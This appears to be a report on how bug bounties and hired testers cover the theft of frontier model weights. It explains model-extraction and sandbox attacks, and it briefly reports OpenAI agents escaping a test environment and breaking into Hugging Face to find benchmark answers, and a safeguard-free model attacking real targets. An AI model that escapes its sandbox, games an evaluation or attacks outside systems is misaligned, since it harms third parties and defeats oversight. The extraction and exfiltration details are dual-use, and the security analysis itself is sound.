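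According to a September 2026 copy of AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting*, anyone who targets a customer's assets faces permanent disqualification. AWS also reserves the right to take action against researchers who enter another customer's environment without authorization. Its safe harbor doesn't bind third parties, so Anthropic could still sue a researcher even if AWS had authorized the work.

These bans protect millions of customers who never agreed to be tested. A host can't give strangers permission to look through a hospital's files, and it has no obvious reason to treat an AI developer differently.

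Microsoft has widened its bounty program to include flaws in third-party and open-source code that affect its online services, according to ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update*. That covers software Microsoft gets from others, but not what its customers build on Azure.

### kvmCTF, a test on a machine with nothing to steal

Google pays for one kind of attack on cloud isolation in a separate program called kvmCTF. KVM is a hypervisor, software that divides a physical server into virtual machines and keeps them apart. It is part of Linux, and Google Cloud relies on it. An attacker who rents one virtual machine and escapes from it may be able to take over the server and every other virtual machine on it.

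Google opened the program on June 27, 2024 (*Virtual Escape; Real Reward*, 2024). Participants reserve a time slot, log in to a virtual machine, and attack the physical server it runs on from inside that machine. Google has set the server aside for the contest, and it hosts no other virtual machines. A successful attacker obtains a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked.

| What the attacker achieves | Reward |
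|---|---|
| Full escape from the virtual machine | $250,000 |
| Writing to any part of the server's memory | $100,000 |
| Reading any part of the server's memory | $50,000 |
| Writing to memory only relative to a certain location | $50,000 |
| Crashing the server or blocking its service | $20,000 |
| Reading memory only relative to a certain location | $10,000 |

As in Google's cloud program, a bug that only lets an attacker read data earns much less than one that lets them take control. But a thief who could read all of a server's memory might be able to copy weights while the server was loading them.

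The attack must use a previously unknown flaw in KVM itself. Flaws in QEMU, a program that imitates a virtual machine's hardware, don't count, according to Dark Reading. Participants share the details with Google only after a public patch is available, so that Google doesn't learn of the flaw before other Linux users. In an April 2025 copy of Google's *kvmCTF Overview*, the target was Linux version 6.1.74 on an Intel server processor.

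The program's best-known result is Januscape, a flaw that had been in Linux for about 16 years. Hyunwoo Kim used it in a kvmCTF submission, as The Hacker News (2026) reports. The demonstration he published only crashes the server, but he says he also has an unreleased exploit that can run code on it. Google paid $250,000 for the flaw, according to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026).

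Januscape may not have threatened many model servers. One security specialist told SC Media that most standard systems use the faulty code only when a customer runs one virtual machine inside another, which is an optional feature (*Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*).

Google and its customers shared responsibility for patching the flaw. According to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*, Google fixed its own servers without requiring customers to restart anything, and saw no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. Customers who ran their own hypervisors had to install the patch themselves.

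kvmCTF has limited relevance to weights because an escape helps a thief only if their virtual machine shares a server with something useful. A large model needs all the accelerators in a server, and often in several, so its developer probably rents whole machines and doesn't share them with other customers. Smaller machines that build software or manage accounts are more likely to share a server with other customers' machines.

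The program also omits escapes that don't go through KVM. In October 2026, Paulos Yibelo won $50,000 from the web-hosting company Vercel for a virtual machine escape that Cybernews, in *Massive zero-day*, described as a KVM flaw. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* later reported that the flaw was in Linux's networking code. The escape therefore probably wouldn't have qualified for kvmCTF, even though it gives the attacker control of the same server. AWS said its main computing services were not affected.

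### The misconfigured storage account

The table sorts the main paths to hosted weights by whose bounty program covers each path. It applies when the developer and the host are different companies.

| Path to the weights | Host's program | Developer's program |
|---|---|---|
| The storage service lets another customer read a checkpoint | Covers it | Doesn't cover it |
| A neighboring customer escapes from a virtual machine | Covers some cases, such as KVM flaws in Google's contest | Doesn't cover it |
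| A flaw in the developer's public application exposes a model file | Doesn't cover it | Covers it |
| The developer makes a checkpoint store public by mistake | Doesn't cover it | Probably accepts a report, though Anthropic's exclusion of third-party systems causes some doubt |
| An internal storage account lets too many people or programs read checkpoints | Doesn't cover it | Doesn't clearly authorize anyone to look for it |
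| Someone bribes or deceives a worker at the host's data center | Doesn't cover it | Doesn't cover it |

The internal storage account is the clearest example of a gap between the two programs. Suppose an OpenAI engineer sets up an evaluation job on Azure and, to save time, lets every automated account in the research division read the stored checkpoints. Nothing is visible from the internet, but an intruder who takes over any of those accounts can now copy the weights.

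Microsoft wouldn't pay for a report of this, because its Azure bounty excludes a user's misconfiguration of a service. Its example is an unsafe setting on a storage account. AWS likewise doesn't count a change as a vulnerability if someone with valid credentials and the right permissions made it. These exclusions are reasonable, because a host usually can't tell whether a customer meant to give an account access; only OpenAI, for example, knows which of its programs need to read a checkpoint.

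But OpenAI doesn't authorize outsiders to search its internal storage, so in practice only its own staff and anyone it hires can look for the problem.

When Google stores its own weights, a researcher doesn't have to work out which company is at fault, because Google passes each report to whichever of its panels can pay the most. Its general program also has a standard reward of $100 to $500 for problems with outside systems where Google controls the configuration but not the underlying application. But Google's ownership of both the weights and the storage doesn't bring an internal Gemini checkpoint store into scope.

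OpenAI and Anthropic could close much of this gap under their hosts' current rules. Google lets cloud customers authorize penetration tests of their own applications. AWS lets customers test their own infrastructure on a list of services without prior approval. It also expects some customers to run their own bug bounties, and requires only that these programs stay within the customer's own accounts and resources. Anthropic could therefore invite researchers to examine the permissions on a storage account at AWS, as long as they didn't attack AWS itself or its other customers.

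Azure may be more difficult. Microsoft's testing rules apply equally to outside researchers, customers and the testers customers hire. They prohibit lateral movement and any other action after the first successful exploit. Microsoft may have had only its own systems in mind, but the rules cover all the products, services and infrastructure it owns or manages. Read literally, they would bar a tester hired by OpenAI from using a compromised account on Azure to check whether it gave access to the checkpoint store. OpenAI would be wise to get Microsoft's written agreement before commissioning such a test.

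## What have outside researchers found, and what does the lack of a reported weight theft show?

Outside researchers have recovered one layer from each of two older OpenAI models, and have copied tuned models out of their own test project on Google Cloud. But as of autumn 2026, there seems to be no public account of a bounty hunter reaching the weights of a current model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. This is only weak evidence that the weights are safe, because the bounty rules keep researchers away from most of the places where they might find a path to them.

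### Recovering a model's last layer from its answers

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known result, a model extraction attack that recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models by sending requests to OpenAI's API. Nine of the fourteen researchers worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, so they were not typical bounty hunters.

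A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose a token, it first computes a list of h numbers, called its hidden state. The last layer turns this list into l scores, one for each token in the model's vocabulary:

z = W × g(p),

where p is the prompt, g(p) the hidden state, W the last layer and z the list of scores. W is a table of numbers with l rows and h columns, and l is usually much larger than h. In one of Meta's LLaMA models, for example, l is 32,000 and h is 4,096.

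Every list of scores is therefore a weighted sum of the same h columns of W, so the scores can't vary freely. If h were 2, anyone who had seen two lists that weren't multiples of each other could build every later list from them, however many tokens the vocabulary contained.

To find a model's hidden width h, a researcher sends it more than h random prompts, puts the resulting lists of scores side by side in a matrix Q, and computes the matrix's rank. The rank is the size of the largest set of lists in which none can be built out of the others. It can't exceed h, and in practice it nearly always equals h.

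Rounding errors complicate this because they make every list look slightly new. Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which measures how much the lists vary in each independent direction. Real directions give large values and rounding errors give tiny ones, so the researchers looked for the sharpest drop. They tested the method on six open models whose widths they knew, and for five of them it gave the right width or was off by one. For GPT-2 Small it gave 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

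The same decomposition also gives the last layer, but in unknown coordinates. The researchers obtain W × G, where G is an unknown table with h rows and h columns. They can't work out G from the answers, because

W × g(p) = (W × G) × (G⁻¹ × g(p)).

A model whose last layer is W × G, with hidden states adjusted to match, would give exactly the same scores. Carlini and colleagues proved that nobody can recover W exactly in this way for models built like today's language models.

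OpenAI's API didn't return the full list of scores. It returned the log probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it let customers add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token R that was already the likeliest. For each of the four tokens i, the log probabilities y then reveal the difference between the original scores:

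z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B.

Repeating this for the whole vocabulary gives a complete list of scores for one prompt. The attack needs such a list for more than h prompts, but it was still cheap to run.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
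| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The paper is inconsistent about the last column. The researchers write in one sentence that the full attack worked on all five models, but in a note to the results they write that they didn't run it on the last three, to keep those weights secure. In their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they claim to have recovered the whole layer only for ada and babbage, so the full attack probably worked on just those two.

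### Permission and repairs

OpenAI approved the extraction in advance. Carlini and colleagues chose these five models because they couldn't get permission for any others. OpenAI confirmed that the widths were correct and asked them not to publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models. They deleted the data from the attack. Work like theirs may earn a reward under OpenAI's bounty rules, but it isn't clear whether OpenAI paid for it.

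The researchers had thought of the method in 2020 but didn't realize until October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They built a proof of concept in November and notified the affected companies in December. Google changed its API after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both companies restricted requests that combine the bias setting with log probabilities. The attack is still possible without that combination, but Carlini and colleagues found that it costs about ten times as much. Anthropic had never offered the bias setting, so its models weren't vulnerable.

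Another team, Finlayson and colleagues, discovered the same weakness independently at about the same time. A thief could presumably have discovered it too.

But a thief would have gained little from it, because the last layer is a small part of a model. In the LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, it has

32,000 × 4,096 ≈ 131 million parameters,

or just under 2 percent of the total. In the 65-billion-parameter version, the share is about 0.4 percent. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to go beyond the last layer, because the layers below it aren't simple multiplications.

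*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) goes one layer deeper than earlier work, showing that the pattern of hidden states can reveal a narrow layer beneath the last one. This tells an outsider something about the model's shape, but far less than a copy of the weights would.

Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports that researchers at Xint more recently found a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process that let them move reasoning traces between models. These traces are the intermediate text that a model produces while it works on a problem. The flaw could make it cheaper to distill a rival model, but it doesn't expose any weights.

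### Would Google have paid for the last layer?

When Carlini and colleagues notified Google, its criteria required the exact architecture or exact weights of a confidential model. They recovered the exact hidden width, but that is only one number in a model's architecture. Their copy of the last layer was not exact, even apart from small numerical errors, because it was the original multiplied by an unknown matrix, G. For the smaller LLaMA model, G would contain 4,096², or about 16.8 million, numbers.

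On a strict reading, this attack could never have passed the test for weights. A generous panel could have argued that G doesn't matter much, since W × G would work as well as W in a suitably adjusted model. It could also have accepted the hidden width as architecture. The October 2025 definition would probably rule out both arguments.

Google changed its API anyway. It evidently considers some leaks worth fixing even if they wouldn't clearly earn a reward for model theft, so a lack of such rewards wouldn't mean that nobody had found a leak.

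### Tuned models on Vertex AI

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, got closer to stored weights. In November 2024 it disclosed two flaws in Vertex AI, the platform where Google's cloud customers train and run their own models. The researchers were Ofir Balassiano and Ofir Shaty, according to The Hacker News (2024).

Unit 42's *ModeLeak* explains both flaws. The first involved custom jobs, which let customers run their own code while tuning a model. Each job ran under a service account that had far more access than the person who started it. The researchers could use this account to read and write all the storage in the customer's project. They also downloaded software images from Google's internal repositories, but couldn't tell how serious that was.

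To exploit the second flaw, the researchers altered a model so that it gave them a remote command line when someone deployed it. The account they reached had read-only access, but they used it to obtain credentials for the project's clusters, move from one cluster to another, and download the images of every deployed model. They then found the model files in storage, including adapters, the extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a large language model. Google's console had disabled the export button for such models, but the researchers could copy the adapters directly from storage.

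Unit 42 did all of this in its own test project, so no other customer lost any weights. The researchers also had not copied one of Google's own language models, because an adapter doesn't contain the model it modifies. Google fixed both flaws after Unit 42 reported them.

Unit 42 could follow the path to the model files because the models were its own. Outsiders can't use the same method on Gemini's weights because they can't set up a test copy of Google's internal training and storage systems.

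Unit 42 has since found similar problems on Vertex AI. VPN Central's *Vertex AI Agent Engine default permissions exposed a path* describes how an AI agent on the platform could extract its service account's credentials and read data elsewhere in the customer's project. According to Security Point Break (2026), Google responded by clarifying its documentation and now recommends that customers supply their own service account, limited to the permissions the agent needs.

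Another flaw, published in June 2026, could have exposed models during upload. Unit 42 found that Google's software for Vertex AI stored uploaded models in a bucket (a storage folder in the cloud) with a predictable name, without checking who owned the bucket. An attacker who knew a customer's project ID could create the bucket first and receive the customer's model. The attacker could also replace it with a malicious version for the customer to deploy.

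Unit 42 reported this flaw through Google's bug bounty, according to The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026). Google patched it, and Unit 42 saw no sign that anyone had exploited it. It may be the clearest public example of a bounty report about a flaw that could expose model weights, though the weights at risk were Google's customers', not Gemini's.

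### Gemini's code sandbox

Google also invites selected researchers to live hacking events called bugSWAT, where they work alongside its security team. Roni Carta attended one for language models in 2023 with Joseph Thacker and Justin Gardner, and described their findings in *We Hacked Google A.I. for $50,000* (Carta, 2024). Carta and Gardner returned for the 2024 event in Las Vegas. Google gave them early access to a preview of Gemini, with detailed documentation of its new features.

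*We hacked Google's A.I Gemini and leaked its source code* (Carta, 2025) describes a sandbox in which Gemini could run Python code. Google offered up to $100,000 for an escape from it. At a Google employee's suggestion, the researchers looked for things inside the sandbox that shouldn't be there instead of trying to escape.

They wrote a short program that listed the sandbox's files and found one of 579 megabytes. The sandbox had no internet connection, so they made the program print the file as text, in pieces of about 10 megabytes, and reassembled the pieces on their own computer.

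The file contained source code from Google's internal repository. Google's security team had approved that code for exposure before launch, but the file also contained internal definitions of how Google classifies user data and handles credentials. Google treats these definitions as highly confidential, and an automated step in its build process had added them unnecessarily. The researchers won the event's award for most valuable hacker.

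Gemini sometimes ran code in a version of the sandbox that could send requests to other Google services, such as Google Flights. The researchers also tried to get into this version by manipulating the model's planning, hoping to reach a function that might read files on Google's internal infrastructure. Google's security team checked and found that the sandbox couldn't call that function.

The researchers got neither weights nor access to internal servers. They did get quick answers about what lay beyond the sandbox, which an ordinary bounty hunter wouldn't normally get. Even at an invitation-only event, the target was a product Google was about to release, not the systems that store its weights.

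### Shared hosting at Hugging Face and Replicate

Wiz, a cloud security company, examined two platforms that run many customers' models on shared machines. A customer can attack such a platform by uploading a malicious model. Developers often save models as pickle files, a Python format that can run code when someone opens the file.

Wiz uploaded a specially made pickle file to Hugging Face and used it to run its own code on the company's servers. From there, a malicious model could have gained more privileges and reached other customers' models. Dark Reading's *Critical Bugs Put Hugging Face AI Platform in a 'Pickle'* reports that a second weakness would have let an attacker overwrite the images in a shared container registry, which stores packaged software. TechRadar's *Hugging Face says it fixed some worrying security issues* reports that Wiz and Hugging Face worked together on fixes.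 The findings came out in April 2024.

Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes a similar failure to separate customers at Replicate, which Wiz reported in January 2024. An attacker could have queried customers' private models and intercepted other people's prompts, according to a news report copied on Vulners. Replicate fixed the flaw and found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

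The weights at risk at Hugging Face belonged to its customers. At Replicate, the reported danger was mainly that an attacker could use private models rather than copy them. Nothing suggests that either platform held the unreleased weights of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Still, Wiz thought any company running its customers' code on shared machines would face the same difficulty, a group that could include the cloud hosts of frontier models.

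In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production infrastructure to look for the answers to a benchmark, according to Monroy's *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* (2026). No bounty would have authorized the intrusion, but it showed that the platform was still vulnerable two years after Wiz's work.

### What the published totals leave out

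OpenAI and Google publish some figures about their bounties. In the table, OpenAI's early figures are from Fortune (2023) and its later ones are from Quinn. Google's figures are from its review of the first year of AI bounties, its summary of 2024 (Google, 2025), Kotsovinos and Flynn, TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* and heise.

| Program and period | Published total |
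|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty, first days of April 2023 | 14 flaws, average reward $1,287.50 |
| OpenAI security bounty, to about March 2026 | 417 rewarded flaws, recent average $590.95 |
| Google, generative AI, first year from October 2023 | Over 140 reports, over $50,000 |
| Google, all product abuse including AI, 2024 | Over 250 valid bugs, over $290,000 |
| Google, AI flaws to October 2025 | Over $430,000 |
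| Google, AI flaws including the first months of the AI VRP | $890,000 |
| Google, all programs, 2025 | $17.1 million to 747 researchers |

None of these totals separates model theft from other flaws. They also don't show how many reports concerned internal systems, or what the companies found when they traced a report deeper into their systems. About one in six of Google's first 140 AI reports, or about 23, led to a product change. Any number of those, including zero, could have concerned weights.

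Google's AI reward figures aren't quite consistent either. The first year's rewards and the $400,000 or more that Google reports for the Tokyo bugSWAT in April 2025 together exceed $450,000, yet six months later it gave the total as "over $430,000". Google may have meant a larger sum by that phrase, or it may count some event rewards under other programs.

OpenAI's average is more informative. The program had rewarded 209 flaws by March 2025 and 417 a year later, which is about 52 per quarter. The recent average seems to cover three months, so OpenAI probably paid out roughly

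52 × $591 ≈ $31,000

in that period. It therefore almost certainly didn't pay anyone the $100,000 maximum in those months. If someone had reported an open path to its weights, OpenAI would presumably have considered the finding exceptional, so there was probably no such report that quarter, at least through this program.

Google pays most of its bug bounty money for flaws outside AI. Even if it had paid all $890,000 for AI flaws in 2025, that would have been about 5 percent of the year's rewards. The four bugSWAT events of 2025 produced more than 380 reports and about $2.9 million in rewards, over half of it from the Google Cloud event. A flaw in Google Cloud could matter for weights stored there, but it isn't possible to tell from the totals whether any did.

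### How much public silence should change one's mind

A simple calculation shows how little reassurance the absence of a public report provides. It uses four chances:

- p is the chance, before looking at the public record, that a usable path to the weights exists
- c is the chance that the path lies within a bounty's scope
- d is the chance that a researcher finds it, if it is in scope
- r is the chance that the find becomes public.

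If there is no path, there will be no report. If there is one, the chance of a public report is c × d × r, so the chance of silence is 1 − cdr. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a path exists, given the silence, is

p(1 − cdr) / (1 − pcdr).

In the table, the starting chance that a path exists is 50% (p = 0.5), and researchers are assumed to find half of the paths in scope (d = 0.5). The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any company.

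| Chance that the path is in scope (c) | Chance that a find becomes public (r) | Chance that a path exists, after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.487 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.375 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.479 |

With a narrow scope, years of silence lower the chance only from 50 to about 49 percent. A wide scope makes silence more informative, but most of that benefit disappears if four out of five discoveries stay secret. To bring the chance down to 10 percent, cdr would have to be about 0.89, which means about 0.96 each for c, d and r if they are equal.

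The first row is probably the closest to the real programs, because most weight infrastructure is internal and the rules don't clearly authorize anyone to test it. The value of r is also likely well below 1 at OpenAI and Anthropic, which both require researchers to wait for permission to publish. If r were 0.2 in the first row, the result would be 0.497, almost the same as the starting value.

The stop-and-report clauses reduce these chances further, because a credential that opens a checkpoint store might be made public as an ordinary leak, and nobody outside the company would recognize it as a path to the weights. But d may be rising. Unit 42 used a language model to find the Vertex AI upload flaw, and says analysis that once took days is now much faster.

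The formula makes some simplifying assumptions. It allows for at most one path, treats a find outside the scope as impossible, and ignores false reports. More importantly, it gives the chance that a path existed at some point, not that it is still open. If the company closes every path that researchers report, the chance of an open path after silence is

p(1 − cd) / (1 − pcdr).

In the table's last row, this is about 0.31 instead of 0.479. A program that covers many systems but discloses little can therefore make the weights safer without giving the public much evidence about whether they were ever exposed.

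The absence of a publicly reported theft doesn't show that none has happened, because the public would hear of one only if someone detected it and then disclosed it. US agencies have reported distillation instead. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that six AI firms based in China had used it on a large scale to copy the abilities of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

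That could mean rivals find distillation easier than stealing weights. The agencies could also have detected distillation but missed theft. Distillation requires huge numbers of requests to the developer's own service, where they are relatively easy to notice, while someone who copied a checkpoint might leave far fewer traces.

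## Is anyone from outside invited to test weight infrastructure by another route?

Anthropic comes closest to publicly confirming that it invites outsiders to test its weight infrastructure. In May 2025, it wrote that hired testers and bounty researchers look for weaknesses that could compromise its protections for model weights, but it didn't say whether they may attack the weight storage itself. OpenAI has hired a security firm to attack environments that probably include some machines holding weights, but it did not name weight storage as a target. It is still unclear whether Google invites such testing.

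The table lists the main routes other than a public bounty. Not every company uses all of them.

| Route | Who chooses the outsider | What the outsider may touch | What may become public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private bounty | The company | Systems on a private list | Usually nothing without the company's permission |
| Hired security firm | The company | Whatever the contract allows, which can include internal networks | Usually only what the company decides to announce |
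| Government institute | The company and the government, by voluntary agreement | Models, sometimes without their safeguards | Findings from either side |
| Embedded evaluator | The company | Internal documents, tools and staff | At the highest level of access, findings that the company can redact but not veto |
| Reviewer or incident investigator | Usually the company | Unredacted reports and records | The outsider's own report |

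### Absent and undisclosed invitations

If a company doesn't say whether outsiders test a system, its silence is harder to interpret than a yes or a no, because it has good reasons to keep a real invitation secret. Researchers in a private bounty may not be allowed to mention it, and contracts for penetration tests are normally confidential. If a company named the firm testing its checkpoint store, a thief might steal the firm's notes to learn how to get in.

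Anthropic keeps some details of its weight security secret. It removed a passage about its two-party controls from the public version of its February 2026 Risk Report, citing public safety. In the August edition, it redacted caveats on six of its ten listed controls without identifying the six, according to a security blogger's reading, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic would probably also say little about who tests these controls.

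To conclude that no invitation exists, we would need a statement that rules one out. Something close to that exists for external model evaluators. Anthropic said in July 2026 that external model evaluations use API access, while internal ones run on its own infrastructure. This is fairly good evidence that external evaluators don't normally handle the weights. For most other groups, we can conclude only that no invitation has been disclosed.

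### OpenAI's hired attackers

In its March 2025 announcement, OpenAI described the work of the security firm SpecterOps as continuous simulated attacks across OpenAI's infrastructure, "including corporate, cloud and production environments". The word "including" means the list may be incomplete.

Even the three named environments could bring the attackers close to weights. The corporate environment contains staff accounts, the cloud environment could contain stored checkpoints, and some production servers must load the weights. SpecterOps therefore probably had permission to attack some systems from which a thief could reach weights. If any of those systems were on Azure, getting Microsoft's agreement first would have been wise, because Microsoft bans lateral movement.

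OpenAI didn't mention training clusters, checkpoint storage or research systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They also broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure, according to OpenAI president Brockman in *The Defender's Window*. He doesn't specify which research systems they entered or whether any held weights. It isn't clear whether SpecterOps had ever tested those systems.

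SpecterOps would be well suited to the job. It lists OpenAI among the organizations where it has worked with attackers and defenders (SpecterOps, 2026), and it develops BloodHound, a tool for finding the paths that lead to an organization's critical assets. A hired team can have permission to keep going after finding a leaked credential, whereas a bounty hunter has to stop. Neither company's announcement reveals how far SpecterOps got.

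OpenAI has since announced other outside testing. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* reports a plan to hire red-teaming organizations, which simulate attackers, to "test systems". The plan was meant to help stop criminals from misusing OpenAI's models, so the systems were probably the models and their safeguards. The partnership with Cathedral Systems, announced in November 2026, covers OpenAI's own defenses and might reach further into its internal systems.

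OpenAI also does much of this work itself. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes a security sprint in which more than 250 people, including research staff, used the company's models to look for flaws across more than 100 service areas. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Some of these were probably already known, since the teams began by collecting existing findings.

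Brockman writes that OpenAI's models also search continuously for accounts with too many permissions. These searches could catch an evaluation job that lets every automated account in the research division read the checkpoints. But OpenAI chooses where to look and which results to publish, and neither description of this work mentions outside testers.

### Anthropic's hired testers

Anthropic's protections for weights are part of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards for its more dangerous models. When Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it listed six ways someone might attack. These included phishing employees, tampering with outside software and breaking into offices, all of which its public bounty now excludes. Anthropic needs hired testers or its own staff to check its defenses against these attacks.

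Anthropic said it would keep working with outside experts, through penetration tests and bug bounties, to find flaws in its systems and products that "could compromise our model weight protections". The experts also simulate attacks to check that the safeguards work as intended.

This could mean that the experts attack the protections around the weights, or only that they look for a first way in from outside. The first reading seems more likely for the penetration testers, because nobody can check from a public website whether an employee really needs a colleague's approval to open a checkpoint.

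It's harder to say what the bounty researchers could do. Anthropic's security bounty was still private in May 2025, so it may have given invited researchers access to internal systems. Or Anthropic may have meant only that a flaw in a public application can be the first step toward the weights.

Anthropic's safety policy at the time also called for periodic, independent tests by renowned experts who had done well in hacking competitions, and for an audit of a sample of its controls. Outside auditors had already reviewed an early design of the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. Anthropic didn't name the auditors or testers or publish their results.

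These plans may have changed. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and said the earlier lists of required controls had been "overly rigid". The appendix on weight security in Anthropic's Risk Report from that month lists ten controls but doesn't mention outside testing. This is only weak evidence that the testing has stopped, because the appendix describes the defenses rather than how Anthropic checks them.

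The table suggests how a hired team could test five of the ten controls. Anthropic hasn't said whether anyone runs these tests.

| Control | A test that would check it |
|---|---|
| A second employee must approve access to weights | Take over one account and try to get approval with a plausible excuse |
| The network limits how fast data can leave | Try to move a very large dummy file out, quickly and then slowly |
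| Sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved networks | Use a valid credential from an outside computer |
| Privileged cloud accounts must sign in again every hour | Steal a session and see how much it gives access to before it expires |
| The network separates systems by sensitivity | Start on a less sensitive machine and try to reach a checkpoint store |

The speed limit shows why an actual attempt matters. Anthropic describes its weights as several terabytes in size. Suppose a thief wants two terabytes, and that up to one megabyte a second can leave without an alarm. The theft takes

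2,000,000 MB / 1 MB per second = 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days.

If the thief could shrink the weights sixteenfold, as Brown and colleagues did with a small model, the theft would take about a day and a half. An auditor can confirm from the settings that a limit exists. A hired team that tries to get the file out might also find a route the limit doesn't cover, or an alarm nobody answers.

A team's failure to reach the weights would prove little about whether the most capable thieves could. Anthropic doesn't claim that ASL-3 stops states that specifically target the company, or insiders who can get access to systems that process weights. According to rud.is, Anthropic added in the August report that no frontier developer currently meets that standard.

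Anthropic expects the companies that host its models to have equivalent controls, including penetration testing. So testers hired by those companies may also be working on systems that hold Claude's weights. Anthropic doesn't say whether it sees the testers' results.

### Google's hired testers

Most of the decisions Google has made public about outside testers concern its bounties and live hacking events. These don't show whom it hires for deeper tests or what those people may attack.

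Google could authorize a deeper test more easily than its competitors because it hosts Gemini itself. A team it hired would not need another company's permission to follow a path from a public website to a checkpoint store.

If Google has disclosed such tests, the disclosure is most likely in the security sections of the reports it publishes under its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks from its most capable models.

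### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models from several companies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes OpenAI as one of the first companies to enter into voluntary agreements with them. Because the agreements are voluntary, a company can presumably refuse them access to the systems that store its model weights.

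The institutes often get more access than customers do. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says both institutes received early versions of its jailbreak classifiers and found a range of vulnerabilities in them. In July 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 without its normal safeguards and deliberately gave it internet access, and the model attacked real targets online.

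AISI reported this on August 4. Anthropic wrote in its August Risk Report that it had not yet reviewed the transcripts, so AISI seems able to publish serious findings without waiting for the company. But these findings are about the model's behavior, and a tester can remove a model's safeguards without getting a copy of its weights.

Government assessors may have examined some of the infrastructure that holds Anthropic's weights. Anthropic offers Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Those clouds presumably hold copies of the model's weights, and the government presumably checks the security of any cloud that handles its secrets. The results of those checks would probably not be public.

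### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a company but for someone else. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators for AI laboratories in a September 2026 essay, and that OpenAI promised something similar. Anthropic's arrangement had begun by mid-October. The article doesn't report that OpenAI's had begun, and it mentions no promise from Google.

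The first evaluators are six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access* reports that they have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. METR will assess Anthropic's models, safety practices and risk management. None of the reports mentions attacks on weight storage.

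Employee-level access doesn't necessarily include the weights. At Anthropic, even an employee who needs them has to give a reason, use a physical security key and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. METR's staff could probably read about these controls and ask the security team about them, but they would need separate permission to try to bypass the controls.

Anthropic has let an outsider test one of its internal defenses before. A METR employee spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking the system that monitors how Anthropic's staff and agents use its models, according to rud.is. The employee found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. No public bounty hunter could have tested this system. It doesn't store weights, but the test is the best sign so far that outsiders could one day be allowed to test the systems that do.

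METR has more freedom to publish than most outsiders. Anthropic can't veto its findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing what Anthropic removed. Accounts differ on how the restrictions work. Reuters reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR. An earlier version of the story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, says Anthropic can redact customer data, privileged information and some architecture details, which would mean METR may see them. UA.News also describes the restrictions as redactions.

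Neither list includes weaknesses in weight storage, though the lists may be incomplete. Anthropic would probably want to redact them, since it redacts such details from its own reports. METR could still reveal that it had found a serious weakness, which a bounty hunter couldn't do without approval.

Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators, with METR at the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at this level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report. Anthropic is also in talks with Hugging Face, which might be more interested in security testing because it recently suffered a break-in.

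Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people could not audit a frontier laboratory. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks, but Krell pointed out that banks get whole teams. If METR has to cover model behavior, incidents and safety practices with six people, it may have little time for weight storage.

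Experts quoted by Reuters also worry about independence, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. The companies had earlier sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, partly because they feared leaking trade secrets. This could be a particular problem for weight security, because details that help the public judge the risk can also help a thief plan the theft.

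### Auditors

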